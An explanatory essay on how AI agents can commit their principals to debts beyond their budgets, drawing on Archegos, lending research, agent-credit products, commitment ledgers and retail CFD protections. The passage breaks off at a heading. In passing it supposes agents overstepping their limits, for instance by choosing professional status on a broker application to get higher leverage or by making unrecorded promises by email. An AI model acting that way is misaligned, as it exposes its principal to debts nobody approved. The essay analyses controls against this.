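Even careful creditors can allow too much debt if each sees only its own share. This happened to some of the world's largest banks in their dealings with Archegos Capital Management, which invested Bill Hwang's fortune.

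Lending to hedge funds had looked safe. Aggregate US data suggested that borrowers put up collateral worth about 130 percent of their loans on average, according to Fortune (2021). Ten banks had more than 75 percent of the business, so they could largely dictate the terms.

Archegos mainly used total return swaps, in which a bank typically buys shares and passes their gains and losses on to its client. As BloombergQuint's *Leveraged Blowout* explains, Archegos put up part of the price as margin, and the bank financed the rest and reported itself as the owner of the shares. If Archegos put up $20 million for a swap on $100 million of shares and the shares fell 30 percent, it would owe the bank $30 million, or $10 million more than its margin.

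BTW Media notes that each bank could see only the swaps on its own books, so it depended on what Archegos told it about those at other banks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in a complaint that Archegos had positions of $160 billion at its peak, with about $36 billion of its own money. In late March 2021, several of its largest holdings fell and it couldn't meet its margin calls. The banks then tried to sell many of the same shares at once.

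| Bank | Loss it reported |
|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | $5.5 billion |
| Nomura | $2.9 billion, including $0.6 billion expected later |
| Morgan Stanley | $0.9 billion |
| UBS | $0.8 billion |

A news report archived by CIMPLE gives the figures for Credit Suisse, Nomura and UBS. The four losses total about $10.1 billion, which matches the rough figure of $10 billion in Fortune's *Here's how much big banks have lost so far* (2021).

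Some of Archegos's creditors protected themselves, but this did not limit what Archegos owed in total. Wells Fargo lost nothing, and told Fortune (2021) that it had been "well collateralized at all times over the last week". According to *In Archegos fire sale, Credit Suisse, Nomura burned by slow exit*, early reports suggested that the banks that sold fastest lost the least. But a bank that sells quickly may push down the price the others get, leaving them with larger unpaid claims on the same client.

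Credit Suisse's own risk figures did not show that Archegos was likely to default. At the end of 2020, the bank put the chance of default below 0.15 percent for 90 percent of the exposure to financial institutions that its internal model covered. *What good are risk disclosures anyway?*, a Risk.net article, says it is highly likely that this 90 percent included Archegos.

Archegos shows how heavily lenders rely on a borrower's own account of its other debts. It doesn't show that banks would lend as much to an honest client, because the case involved fraud. A jury convicted Hwang and the firm's finance chief, Patrick Halligan, and BTW Media reports prison sentences of 18 years for Hwang and 8 for Halligan. Honest answers would have revealed much of the danger, and the fund manager Andrew Beer told AFP that no bank would have made these deals if it had known about the others. An agent that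 orders from ten suppliers in one morning could cause a smaller version of the problem without lying, because none of the invoices exists yet when it answers questions about its debts.

### Borrowing from several lenders in turn

Better information would help, but *Sequential Banking* (Bizer and DeMarzo, 1992) showed that it doesn't fully solve the problem. In the paper's model, a borrower can take a loan from one bank and then another from a second bank. The second bank can see the first loan and sets its own rate accordingly. But the extra debt makes the first loan riskier, because a borrower who owes more keeps less of the reward for working hard and so becomes more likely to default. The first bank has already fixed its interest rate, so it gets nothing for the added risk, which it bears even if it has the right to be paid first.

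A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose a borrower with one $10,000 loan has a 5 percent chance of default, that lenders recover nothing after a default, and that they only want to break even. The first bank must then ask for

10,000 / 0.95 = $10,526

If a second loan of $10,000 raises the chance of default to 15 percent, the first bank can expect to get back only 0.85 × $10,526 = $8,947, an average loss of $1,053. The second bank breaks even by charging a repayment of $10,000 / 0.85 = $11,765.

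A first bank that foresees this will ask for $11,765 from the start. The borrower then pays for the risk of a second loan whether or not they take one, so they have less reason to avoid one. Bizer and DeMarzo found that borrowers end up with higher interest rates, more debt and more defaults than if they could credibly promise to borrow from only one bank.

The human borrower in this model suffers from a default, but an agent has no money of its own to lose, so only its training and instructions give it a reason to stop borrowing. An agent can also apply to ten lenders within an hour. Many lenders report new loans to credit bureaus only about once a month, so the tenth lender may know less about the borrower's existing debts than the second bank in the model does.

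Loan contracts can provide a partial remedy. A lender can make the borrower promise not to take on more debt elsewhere, and demand immediate repayment if the borrower breaks the promise. This discourages a principal who knows about the clause from borrowing more. But if an agent breaks the promise by accident, the principal may have to repay the first loan early while also owing the second.

### Checks that do hold debts down

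In everyday business, several practices keep an agent's debts well below the worst case.

**Limits on new accounts.** Lenders and suppliers usually give a new customer little or no credit. This works well against an agent that opens accounts in a hurry, but thirty new accounts with $500 of credit each still allow $15,000 of debt.

A supplier's credit check may bring a person into the process before the first order ships if it requires bank details, trade references and a company officer's signature. For a principal, this may be more useful than the credit limit itself, because that person can refuse to open the account. But later orders normally go through without another check. Some checks also take only minutes, such as the one for Faire's $20,000 of credit for new shops.

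A supplier can buy **trade-credit insurance** against customers who don't pay. The insurer sets a maximum for each customer and typically covers up to about 90 percent of the loss, so the supplier still bears part of it. An insurer that covers many suppliers can add up what they have all shipped to one customer and refuse to cover further shipments. The Archegos banks couldn't add up their combined exposure in this way. But the insurer doesn't see the customer's cloud bills, brokerage account or debts to uninsured suppliers. If the insurer pays a claim, it can usually pursue the customer for the money, so the principal still owes the debt.

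Credit bureaus collect information on companies' loans and late payments and share it with lenders. In the euro area, central banks also keep a database called AnaCredit, which covers bank loans to companies once a borrower owes a bank at least €25,000. These records make it harder to borrow from many banks unnoticed. They cover supplier credit less well, because many small suppliers report nothing, and a contract for future deliveries may not appear in any of them until an invoice is overdue.

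US law also requires credit card issuers to consider whether a consumer can afford the payments, but business cards are generally exempt.

These practices matter most for a principal with little money or a short credit history. If an agent works for a new company with $3,000 in the bank, creditors may well refuse to let the agent owe much more than that. An established company passes the same checks easily.

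### Credit for agents in 2026

Several companies now offer credit specifically for AI agents. Much depends on whether they judge the agent or the person behind it.

Bank of Bots, a US company, announced in April 2026 what it called the first loan to an AI agent. The Paypers' *Bank of Bots emerges from stealth with financial infrastructure for AI agents* reports that the agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key, received the money in a dollar-linked digital currency, and was to manage the repayments itself. Its human operator had passed an identity check but took no part in the application. An agent can't legally be a debtor, so if it failed to repay, the operator would be the obvious person for the lender to pursue, depending on the contract.

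The company has also developed a credit score for agents, according to FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026). In principle, this could strengthen the argument that creditors keep an agent's debts in check, because a lender that looked only at the agent's own income and balance would have no reason to lend it much more than it could repay from its budget.

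A lender may still learn little about an agent from a good repayment record, because the agent's principal may be topping up its balance whenever a payment is due. Cryptographic keys are also free to create, so if a lender gave $200 of credit to every new key, an operator could borrow $10,000 by giving each of 50 agents its own. The lender can prevent this by setting one limit for each verified operator, but it is then judging the operator again rather than the agent.

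Other products rely on different security:

- Agent Credit, which Product Hunt's *Agent Credit* (2026) lists as launched in February, lets an agent borrow through Aave, a lending system that runs on public blockchains. Aave's ordinary loans require collateral worth more than the loan, so somebody must already have put up the money.
- ClawCredit offers credit lines for computing power and for x402 payments, according to FeedBagel's *ClawCredit Offers Autonomous Credit Lines for AI Agents*. Agents register with an invite code, which can keep the number of borrowers small but shows nothing about whether they can repay.
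- Natural, a start-up that provides payments and credit for agents, has arranged to borrow up to $100 million from the investment firm Upper90, FinTech Global's *Natural lands $100m credit line for AI agent payments* reports. A large credit line gives it the means to lend more, though its own lender will presumably watch its losses.

A company's agent may simply use the company's existing access to credit. *In the agent age you won't apply for financial products*, a marketing article by the French business lender Defacto, describes a hypothetical software company whose agent can get a 2 percent discount by paying a supplier early. The company is €180,000 short for eleven days, so the agent requests the money, accepts the terms and pays the supplier before the finance director reads the morning summary.

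This could be a good decision. If the discount applies to the full €180,000, it saves €3,600, while eleven days' interest at, say, 12 percent a year is about €650. But the plan depends on a customer paying on Thursday. If the customer pays late, the company owes €180,000 that no person there chose to borrow. Defacto could reasonably lend the money because the company can probably repay it, even if the company meant its agent to spend only €1,000.

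### What cryptocurrency changes

A bank can check a customer's identity, block a payment or freeze an account. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that cryptocurrency removes these controls because an agent can hold money at an address that isn't tied to a name, and nobody can normally reverse its transactions. Similarly, Gong (2026) writes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that an agent can't become a customer of a traditional financial firm without passing identity checks and other procedures, but software can already use lending and trading systems on public blockchains directly.

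Marino and Juels point out that exchanges can still check identities when someone converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and that the issuers of some dollar-linked currencies can freeze funds. They add that users can often avoid these controls by choosing lax providers.

Anonymity also limits an agent's debts, because a lender that doesn't know who the borrower is can't sue them and so has to demand collateral first. If an agent borrows $7,000 against $10,000 of ether and never repays, the lender can normally claim only the ether, not the principal's house or bank account. An agent can also lose a lot of cryptocurrency without going into debt. In one mishap that Marino and Juels describe, an agent meant to send someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. The agent already held the tokens, so the mistake created no debt.

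The danger to the principal returns when a lender combines easy access with a verified identity. Bank of Bots' loan went to a digital wallet that the agent controlled, so the agent could spend the money almost anywhere and no bank could reverse the payments. The lender also knew who the operator was. Such an operator has less protection against a mistaken payment than a bank customer, and the lender can pursue them more easily than it could pursue an anonymous borrower.

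### A limit based on the principal's means

Suppose creditors between them will let any customer owe up to a quarter of what it owns, and that they share enough information to enforce this. Three principals each give an agent $1,000:

| Principal | What it owns | What creditors allow | Compared with the agent's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student | $3,000 | $750 | Less than the budget |
| A café | $80,000 | $20,000 | 20 times the budget |
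| A company | $20 million | $5 million | 5,000 times the budget |

Creditors do limit the credit they extend voluntarily, roughly according to what the principal can pay. For the student, this limit may work as well as a spending control. For the company, it rules out a $50 million debt but would allow an agent with $1,000 to commit $5 million. Real creditors don't share all their information, so the total could be higher, and debts from accidents or price jumps would add to it. A principal with more assets can therefore rely less on its creditors to keep an agent within budget.

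## Counting commitments against the budget when they are made

If creditors would let a principal owe far more than its agent's budget, the principal has to enforce the budget itself. The most direct way is to keep a commitment ledger, a record that deducts the maximum cost of each promise from the budget when the agent makes the promise, not when payment is due. If the final cost is lower, the difference goes back into the budget.

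### The Antideficiency Act

US federal agencies have long worked under a rule of this kind. The Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials to "make or authorize an expenditure or obligation exceeding an amount available", as quoted in GAO's *Antideficiency Act* (2009). Because the ban covers obligations as well as expenditures, an official with $10,000 left who orders $15,000 of furniture breaks the law on the day of the order, even if the bill arrives next year. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006) points out that the government has to keep track of its obligations, while private individuals have no legal duty to do so.

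GAO notes that the Act also bars agencies from promising money before Congress has provided it. An agent with a monthly budget needs the same rule. If it takes out a twelve-month subscription, the full year's price must fit within the money it has now, because the principal may decide not to top up the budget next month.

Officials who break the Act face discipline that can include suspension, according to the text reproduced in PEER's *Antideficiency Act* (2019). An AI agent has no job or salary to lose, so punishment can't deter it in the same way. Punishment doesn't always deter people either, and violations can go unreported for years. The first entry for fiscal 2025 in GAO's *Antideficiency Act Reports* is a $498,095 violation that the Department of Labor committed in September 2017 and reported in October 2024. The principal of an AI agent would do better with software that blocks orders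 that would exceed the budget.

Many companies already have software that does part of this for their employees' purchases. When someone raises a purchase order for $3,000, the software marks $3,000 of the department's budget as committed, before the order appears on the balance sheet. When the company pays the invoice, the software moves the amount from committed to spent.

### A ledger for $10,000

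Suppose an agent has a budget of $10,000, all of it in cash. In one morning it makes four commitments:

- It orders $3,000 of stock on net 30 terms.
- It takes out a one-year subscription at $100 a month, or $1,200 in total, and pays the first $100 immediately.
- It sells a put on 100 shares with a strike price of $40, so it may have to buy the shares for $4,000.
- It starts a cloud job that can cost at most $300 under the account's quotas.

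The first four rows of the ledger cover that morning, and the rest cover the following weeks.

| Event | Paid | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders the stock | $0 | $3,000 | $7,000 |
| It starts the subscription | $100 | $4,100 | $5,800 |
| It sells the put | $100 | $8,100 | $1,800 |
| It starts the cloud job | $100 | $8,400 | $1,500 |
| The cloud job ends and costs $180 | $280 | $8,100 | $1,620 |
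| The put expires unused | $280 | $4,100 | $5,620 |
| The agent pays for the stock and a second month of the subscription | $3,380 | $1,000 | $5,620 |

At noon on the first day, the agent can commit only another $1,500. Its accounts still hold $9,960, because it has paid $100 and received, say, a $60 premium for the put. The ledger leaves out the premium because income should raise the budget only if the principal decides that the agent may spend it. A control based only on cash would have let the agent promise almost $10,000 more.

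Paying for the stock doesn't change the available amount, because the ledger deducted the $3,000 weeks earlier. The available amount also wouldn't have changed if the shares had fallen to $25 and the agent had been required to buy them under the put. The agent would have paid $4,000 for shares worth $2,500, and the ledger would have moved $4,000 from reserved to paid. The principal wouldn't have had to add money to cover the loss.

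### The admission rule

Before the agent does anything that could cost money, the ledger applies one test:

paid + open reserves + worst case of the new action ≤ budget

At noon on the first day, a $1,400 order passes and a $1,600 order fails. As long as the worst-case estimates are right and every commitment goes through the ledger, the principal's exposure can't exceed $10,000, no matter when the bills arrive or how many orders the agent splits its spending into.

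An action that could cost an unlimited amount fails the test whatever the budget, so the ledger would block short sales, uncovered calls and the onion contract. It would have allowed Project Vend's shop to buy the 400 pounds of onions for $260, or to sign the contract if the engineer had agreed to cap the payment at $200.

GAO interprets the Antideficiency Act in much the same way. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, a decision about the regulator's leases, GAO concluded that an agency breaks the Act if it accepts a liability that is outside its control and has no fixed limit it can determine at the time. An open-ended indemnity breaks the Act for this reason.

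An indemnity with a fixed cap of, say, $2,000 lets an agent keep making other purchases, because its ledger has to reserve only that amount. If the indemnity were limited instead to whatever money is left when the loss occurs, the ledger would have to reserve the whole available balance, which would block every other purchase. GAO recommended that kind of limit in 1982 but later accepted the objections that the contractor might find nothing left and that the agency might have to spend its entire balance on a single claim.

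Open-ended indemnities are common in the terms of online services. The Justice Department's *Online Terms of Service Agreements with Open-Ended Indemnification Clauses* concluded that an official with authority to make contracts breaks the Antideficiency Act by accepting one. Federal agencies are also protected by *Unenforceability of Unauthorized Obligations* (2013), a standard contract clause that makes such indemnities unenforceable against the government. A private company doesn't get this protection automatically. If it applied the admission rule strictly, its agent couldn't sign up for many ordinary services, including free ones. A practical compromise is for a person to review the terms of the services the agent needs and accept their indemnity risk separately, while the ledger rejects all other open-ended indemnities.

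### Reserving the money before acting

When an agent checks the ledger before making a commitment, the ledger also needs to hold the money. Suppose $1,500 is available and two agents each want to place a $1,000 order. If both check the ledger at the same moment, both find enough money, and together they commit $2,000. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, therefore distinguishes a preliminary check, which can reject an action but holds nothing, from a reservation, which sets aside the maximum the action could use before it starts.

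The ledger has to check and deduct in a single step that no other request can interrupt. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a system that estimates the reserve for an action, deducts it from a shared ledger in one such step, and then issues a permit for that action alone. The permit becomes invalid if the relevant facts change before the agent uses it, so an agent with a permit to buy at one price would have to ask again if the price rose.

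In Khan's (2026) *Token Budgets* tests without this precaution, several agents sharing a budget that didn't lock during updates exceeded it in all 30 runs. They never exceeded it when the budget locked properly. Khan also wrote a budget library in the programming language Rust that makes this mistake harder to make, because a program that uses the same money twice won't compile. With only one agent, a four-line counter worked just as well.

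Khan's study also documents 63 incidents, drawn from public bug reports on 21 software projects, in which AI agents overran their budgets. The largest loss was about $2,150. The reports can't show how common overruns are, because Khan searched for projects that had them. A wider list of 110 entries includes missing features as well as incidents. The most common problem on that list was an agent that kept retrying a failed task (27 entries), while 11 entries involved one agent handing work to several others.

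The ledger also needs a rule for unclear outcomes. If the connection fails just after an agent submits an order, the agent may not know whether the supplier accepted it. The reserve should stay in place, because the invoice may still come. *Agent libOS* charges the full reserve in such cases if it has no better figure.

*When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) reports an experiment that used this method for 221 paid requests to AI models. The provider confirmed charges of about $0.12 for 215 of them. The system kept the reserves for the other six, which made up two thirds of the experiment's maximum possible cost of $0.36. It also refused one task because the task's reserve of about $0.04 was larger than its allowance of $0.025.

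### A proof for every action

A total budget is easy to check, but a principal may also want to restrict what the agent buys and how it uses private documents. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to enforce all these conditions together. The principal writes the conditions in a formal language. Before each use of a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action meets the conditions. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and performs the action only if the proof is correct.

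The Airlock works out what the agent has to prove from the conditions and a description of the tool. If *s* is the current state of affairs, the agent must show that

every state the tool could lead to from *s* satisfies the conditions

The agent usually can't see everything, so it must show this for every *s* that fits what it can see. It must also show that the description allows at least one outcome. Otherwise an action that the description doesn't cover would pass automatically, because a claim about "every outcome" is true when there are no outcomes.

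In the paper's main example, a travel agency's AI agent books a three-night trip for a family. It may commit at most €2,000, fees included, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so the Airlock refuses. The agent then has the hotel rated, and it scores 5. The agent next finds a hotel rated 8 and commits €900 for the first night. A simpler control, such as a cap of €600 per night, would also protect the budget, but it would rule out a trip at €900, €500 and €500, even though the €1,900 total is within the budget.

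For the budget alone, the proof comes down to the admission rule. The Airlock records each payment's limit in a ledger before it asks the payment provider to allow the payment. For each payment, this should ensure that

amount charged ≤ limit given to the provider ≤ amount reserved

Across all payments, the total charged can't exceed the total reserved, and the Airlock never lets the total reserved exceed €2,000. This works only if the provider respects its limits. If it lets merchants collect more, the ledger must reserve the extra amount too. With the extra 15 percent that card networks allow on many online purchases, the €900 room needs a reserve of €1,035.

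Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the conditions hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent does, even if it is malicious. A computer has checked the proofs. The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The most demanding is that each tool's description includes every outcome that can happen, though it may also include some that never do. Suppose the agent has committed €1,980 and the last hotel adds a €60 city tax that the booking tool's description doesn't mention. The agent's proof would be correct, but the family would owe €2,040.

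The method also depends on the agent finding a proof in time. That should be easy for a budget, which needs only one inequality, but harder for conditions that involve hidden information or many possible outcomes. The paper doesn't measure how often agents succeed or how much useful work they complete. Until someone measures this, an ordinary ledger is the more practical choice for a principal that only wants to limit spending.

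### Handing part of the budget to other agents

An agent that delegates work can pass on parts of its budget, but the parts must not add up to more than the whole. Ye and Tan (2026) set out rules for this in *Agent Contracts*. They suggest keeping back 10 to 15 percent for unexpected costs and dividing the rest, for example in proportion to each task's difficulty. With a $10,000 budget, a 10 percent reserve and three tasks weighted 3, 2 and 1, the agents doing them get $4,500, $3,000 and $1,500. When an agent finishes, its unused money returns to a common pool.

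This fixes the problem of the five cards with $300 limits and a $1,000 budget, as long as a new agent's allowance always comes out of an existing one. An agent that returns money to the pool must also keep enough to cover what it owes. If the second agent has paid $500 of its $3,000 and owes another $2,000 for an order on net 30 terms, it can return only $500. A system that counted only payments would return $2,500 and let another agent spend money owed to the supplier.

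The experiments in *Agent Contracts* measured tokens rather than dollars, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models, which newer ones have since replaced.

| Experiment | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking code, 70 problems | 34,606 tokens on average, 60.0% solved | 3,461 tokens, 52.9% solved |
| Research by three agents, 50 topics | One run failed badly | The shares never exceeded the total budget |
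| Crisis messages, 24 scenarios | One agent never submitted an answer | 23% fewer tokens, similar quality |

A fourth experiment tested a model on 50 logic puzzles under three sets of limits. Under the strictest, with no extended reasoning and a 30-second timeout, the model solved 70 percent. With more reasoning and 90 seconds, it solved 86 percent.

Several changes could have contributed to the 90 percent saving in the coding experiment. The limited agents had a token budget, saw how much of it they had used, and got three attempts instead of six. They also solved five fewer problems. Ye and Tan found that this difference could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The strongest result is that token use varied far more without limits, which suggests that a few very long runs used much of the total.

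In the research experiment, one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it, even though the budget had been divided correctly among the agents. The system counted a request's tokens only after the request had finished, so it could block the next request but not the one that went over budget. The same delay would be much more serious with money, because one request could be a three-year contract. A commitment ledger avoids this problem by deducting the most a request could cost before the request goes ahead.

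Small programming errors can also defeat these rules. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for coordinating agents, subtracts a new agent's allowance from its parent's budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $1,000 could give another agent an allowance of −$500 and end up with $1,500. The developers fixed this in the next version.

### Promises the ledger never sees

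A ledger can't reserve money for a commitment that nobody has recorded in it. If an agent can email suppliers freely, it can write "we'll take 500 at $12 each" and create a $6,000 debt while the ledger still shows $1,500 available. It can do the same with a phone call, a chat message or a click on "I agree".

Ciliberto and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can act only through the Airlock. They also explain that allowing for unsupervised actions in the tools' descriptions wouldn't help. If the agent could break the contract by email at any moment, no action would be provably safe, and the Airlock would have to refuse everything, including the family's hotel booking.

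The best remedy is to make the agent place each order through a form, which reserves the money before other software sends the order to the supplier. If the agent also needs ordinary email, for instance to ask about prices, the principal can route its messages through a filter that looks for promises. But a filter will miss some, especially those that don't mention a sum. The principal can also tell suppliers in writing that an order is valid only with a purchase order number, which the agent can get only from the ledger.

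Someone should also compare the ledger with incoming invoices, delivery notes and sign-up confirmations. This can reveal unrecorded debts before the agent creates many more, though it can't prevent the first one.

### Estimating the worst case

The worst case for a fixed-price purchase is the price plus tax, delivery and any other charges the merchant may add. For a sold put, it is the full strike price. Other commitments need an estimate, which should come from the contract, the broker or the cloud account's quotas rather than from the agent. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of how well agents predict their own costs, found that their estimates were systematically too optimistic.

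Developers often calculate the highest possible cost of a request to an AI model from the maximum length of its answer. Khan warns that this fails for models that reason before answering, because providers may bill for hidden reasoning that that maximum doesn't cover. Some early estimates for such models were wrong by a factor of ten.

The worst case can also change after the ledger has recorded it, as when the $200 option turned into a $30,000 purchase. The ledger should hold the larger amount from the start unless the principal can be sure that someone or something will close the option in time.

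### The cost of idle money

Cautious estimates leave money unused. In the $10,000 example, the put takes up 40 percent of the budget for weeks, although the agent will probably never have to buy the shares. If the agent gets a good offer for $2,000 in the meantime, the ledger blocks it, even though the agent has nearly $10,000 in the bank.

Khan measured this cost for requests to AI models. The simplest estimation method reserved four to six times what the requests cost. At six times, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average of $0.50 would have to reserve $3,000 a day to spend $500. A method that adjusted to past requests typically reserved about twice the actual cost. Counting the tokens exactly brought the reserve close to the actual cost, but added one to two seconds to each request.

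Releasing reserves quickly frees up money, but it is safe only when nobody can still claim the debt. The ledger in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* never lowers a reserve while the contract runs. If the €900 hotel charges only €850, the other €50 stays locked. This is wasteful but protects against late charges. A less strict ledger could release the €50 once the provider confirms that the hotel can't charge the card again, but not just because a hold on the card has expired.

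A ledger can also reserve too much by adding up worst cases that can't all happen. With a credit spread, for example, it needs to reserve only the maximum loss on the pair of options, provided that it stops the agent from selling the protective option separately.

Some principals will prefer to reserve less than the worst case. Chen's system reserves a conservative estimate of the loss, chosen so that total losses stay within total reserves with a set probability, such as 95 percent. This may be sensible for hundreds of small, unrelated refunds, but it works less well for a few large bets on the same market. It also gives up the certainty that reserves will cover losses, which made the ledger attractive.

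### Debts that remain after the agent stops

Stopping an agent prevents new commitments but doesn't cancel existing ones. If the principal in the $10,000 example disconnects its agent at noon, the supplier will still deliver the stock, the subscription will still run for a year, and the buyer of the put can still sell the principal 100 shares at $40. If the principal moves the $9,960 in the agent's accounts elsewhere, it will have to return as much as $8,400 to meet these commitments.

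Someone has to end each commitment or see it through. The costs on the next day might look like this:

| Commitment | Reserve | Cost of ending it |
|---|---|---|
| Stock order | $3,000 | $450, before the supplier ships |
| Subscription | $1,100 | $550, half of the remaining payments |
| Sold put | $4,000 | $150 to buy it back |
| Cloud job | $300 | $60 for the time already used |
| **Total** | **$8,400** | **$1,210** |

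The principal could therefore settle everything for $1,210 and free the other $7,190. But once the supplier ships, the stock costs the full $3,000, and if the shares fall to $25, buying back the put costs about $1,500 or more.

If a ledger reserves the worst case for every commitment, the reserve covers this, apart from extras such as legal fees or an employee's time. A principal that reserves less must at least keep enough to close everything at the last moment it could act. In the table, reserving $450 for the stock is reasonable only if someone will cancel the order before it ships. If nobody works at weekends and the supplier ships on Saturdays, the reserve has to be $3,000.

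*Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives an exact rule for cloud computing. If *b* is the bill so far, *r* the most the running jobs can cost per hour, *h* the hours needed to shut them down, and *B* the budget, then the system must always maintain

*b* + *r* × *h* ≤ *B*

If an agent has a $500 budget and its jobs cost up to $20 an hour and take up to half an hour to shut down, the system reserves $10 that the agent can't spend on more computing. If the system checks the bill only every 15 minutes, it must also reserve $5 for costs between checks, so it starts the shutdown when a check finds that the bill has passed $485. The bill is then at most $490, and the shutdown adds at most $10, so the total stays within $500.

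The example assumes the system can read the current bill instantly. If billing data arrive a day late, up to $480 of charges may be missing, and setting that amount aside would leave the agent almost nothing to spend. The principal would instead have to calculate the cost from the running jobs.

Long contracts need larger closing reserves. Some federal agencies have set aside money for both the current year of a multiyear contract and the cost of canceling it, according to a text on Wifcon, a website about federal contracting. The cost of canceling falls each year as the supplier recovers more of its start-up costs. Suppose an agent signs a three-year contract at $5,000 a year, and the fee for leaving early is $3,000 after the first year and $1,500 after the second. The principal needs to reserve $8,000 in the first year, $6,500 in the second and $5,000 in the third, instead of $15,000 from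 the start. This works only if the principal can leave after each year and remembers to give notice.

For each commitment, the ledger should therefore record the amount, the other party, the deadline for canceling, the cost of canceling and where to send the notice. A person who takes over from a disconnected agent can then close its commitments in order of urgency without searching through thousands of messages. Someone should also keep the agent's email account open and read it until no reserves remain.

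### Approval by a person

Many proposals have a person approve unusual or expensive actions. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agent payments, checks each action against eight rules, including a limit per transaction and a total budget. It sends actions that fail the check to the owner's phone or other device for approval. Gong would let an agent make small routine payments alone, but would ask a person about new trading partners, unusual amounts and changes to the agent's permissions.

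An approval threshold, like any limit on single purchases, doesn't limit the total. If an agent needs permission only for orders above $500, it can place 30 orders of $490 and owe $14,700 without anyone's approval. A ledger with a $10,000 budget would stop it after 20 orders. Chen's system treats several parts of one refund or purchase as a single action, which prevents the simplest way around a threshold. But it allows unrelated payments below its limit without reserving any money for them, so it would need a separate cap on their total.

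A ledger limits the total an agent can commit, but it doesn't check whether each commitment is sensible. It would let the agent spend $9,000 on a useless machine because $9,000 is within the budget, while a person would probably notice the mistake. A ledger therefore works well alongside a person who decides on individual commitments that are large, long or hard to reverse.

The threshold for human approval should apply to the most the agent could end up owing rather than to the first payment. Otherwise no one will review a free trial that leads to a $1,188 plan. Each approval request should state the full amount and the cancellation terms. Someone who receives 50 requests a day may still start to approve them without reading, which is a reason to set the threshold high enough that requests are rare.

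Waiting for a person to approve an action also creates a timing problem. If the ledger reserves the money when the agent asks, the money sits idle until the person answers. If it doesn't, the agent may have spent the money elsewhere by then. Either choice can work as long as the ledger applies the admission rule again just before the action goes ahead.

In *AESP*, the owner can approve a payment that exceeds the budget, but the approval doesn't add money to cover it. If the owner allows a $3,000 order when only $1,500 is available, the ledger should require the owner to add at least $1,500 to the budget first.

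## Limiting what creditors can collect

A commitment ledger limits what an agent can promise. A principal can instead leave the agent free to make promises and limit how much its creditors can collect. The agent's debts can then exceed the limit, but someone other than the principal bears the loss above it.

### Negative balance protection

A contract for difference (CFD) is a bet with a broker on the price of a share, currency or other asset that the customer doesn't own. In the EU and the UK, the broker must bear any loss larger than a retail customer's account. *Aggregate liability* (2018), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, explains that brokers must limit a retail customer's total liability for CFDs to the funds in the customer's CFD account. Those funds are its cash plus the net unrealized profit on open positions. The broker can't collect from anything the customer keeps with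 it for other purposes.

The EU rule began as a temporary measure in 2018, and national regulators have since made it permanent. The UK version is in *Restrictions on the retail marketing, distribution and sale of contracts for differences*, part of the Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook.

Suppose an agent puts £10,000 into a UK account and takes a £50,000 position in a company's shares, the most the rules allow because a retail client must put up at least 20 percent for shares. If the shares fall by about 10 percent, the broker must close the position as soon as market conditions allow. If they instead open 40 percent lower the next morning, the position loses £20,000. The client can lose only the £10,000 in the account, so the broker loses the other £10,000. Under such a limit, the currency trader who owed 21,333 francs after the Swiss franc jumped in 2015 would have owed nothing.

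The rule doesn't protect professional clients. Large companies are professional clients automatically, while individuals and smaller companies can ask for that status, often to get more leverage. The FCA has warned that some firms pressure customers to claim professional status, and that others redirect customers to related firms in countries without similar protections. It estimates that its retail rules, including the leverage limits, prevent nearly 400,000 people a year from risking more than their original stake.

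Courts can hold clients to this choice. Conventus Law reports a case in which a customer chose professional status when opening an account for spread betting, a type of CFD trading. The account later built up a large negative balance, and the court found that the customer had waived the retail protections. A principal should therefore open the account personally, because an agent filling in the application might choose professional status to get higher leverage.

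The rule's definition of a CFD also leaves out options, futures, swaps and forward rate agreements, so an agent that sells uncovered calls or oil futures gets no protection from it. But according to ESMA's *On identifying derivatives within the scope of the national product intervention measures* (2026), perpetual futures are likely to count as CFDs despite their name, and a firm can't avoid the rules by offering its own insurance fund or voluntary protection. So EU retail clients may have a legal right to protection that customers elsewhere get only if the exchange's terms provide it. The UK rule excludes crypto derivatives because a separate rule already bans their sale to retail clients.

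Even where the protection applies, it covers only one account. An agent that can refill the account from the principal's bank can lose £10,000 several times.

### Loans secured only on collateral

If a non-recourse loan isn't repaid, the lender can take only the collateral. Loans from decentralized lending systems such as Aave usually work this way in practice, as with the agent that borrowed $7,000 against $10,000 of ether.

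If the ether's value falls too close to the debt, the software lets anyone repay part of the loan in exchange for some of the ether at a discount. This normally protects the lenders. But if the price halves before anyone does this, only $5,000 of ether backs a $7,000 debt. The borrower has no financial reason to repay, and the lenders lose $2,000.

The principal has lost the ether but still has the $7,000, unless the agent has spent it badly. The principal can lose at most the $10,000 of ether that the agent put up.

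The lenders in such a system are other users who deposit currency to earn interest. A reserve fund may cover their losses. In November 2022 a trader's failed bet left Aave with about $1.6 million of debt that the collateral didn't cover, and Aave's community later voted to pay it off from its treasury.

Banks make non-recourse loans too, especially on commercial property in the United States, but these usually have exceptions. The borrower or a guarantor may have to repay the whole loan if the borrower commits fraud or takes on other debt without permission. An agent that doesn't know about the second exception could trigger it by accepting credit from a supplier.

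Such exceptions can be surprisingly broad. In *Wells Fargo v. Cherryland Mall* (2011), a Michigan appeals court held a guarantor liable for a shortfall of more than $2 million because the borrower had become insolvent, which the loan documents forbade. A borrower is most likely to become insolvent when the property has lost value, which is when a limit on recourse matters most. Michigan changed its law in 2012.

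### A company that holds the agent's budget

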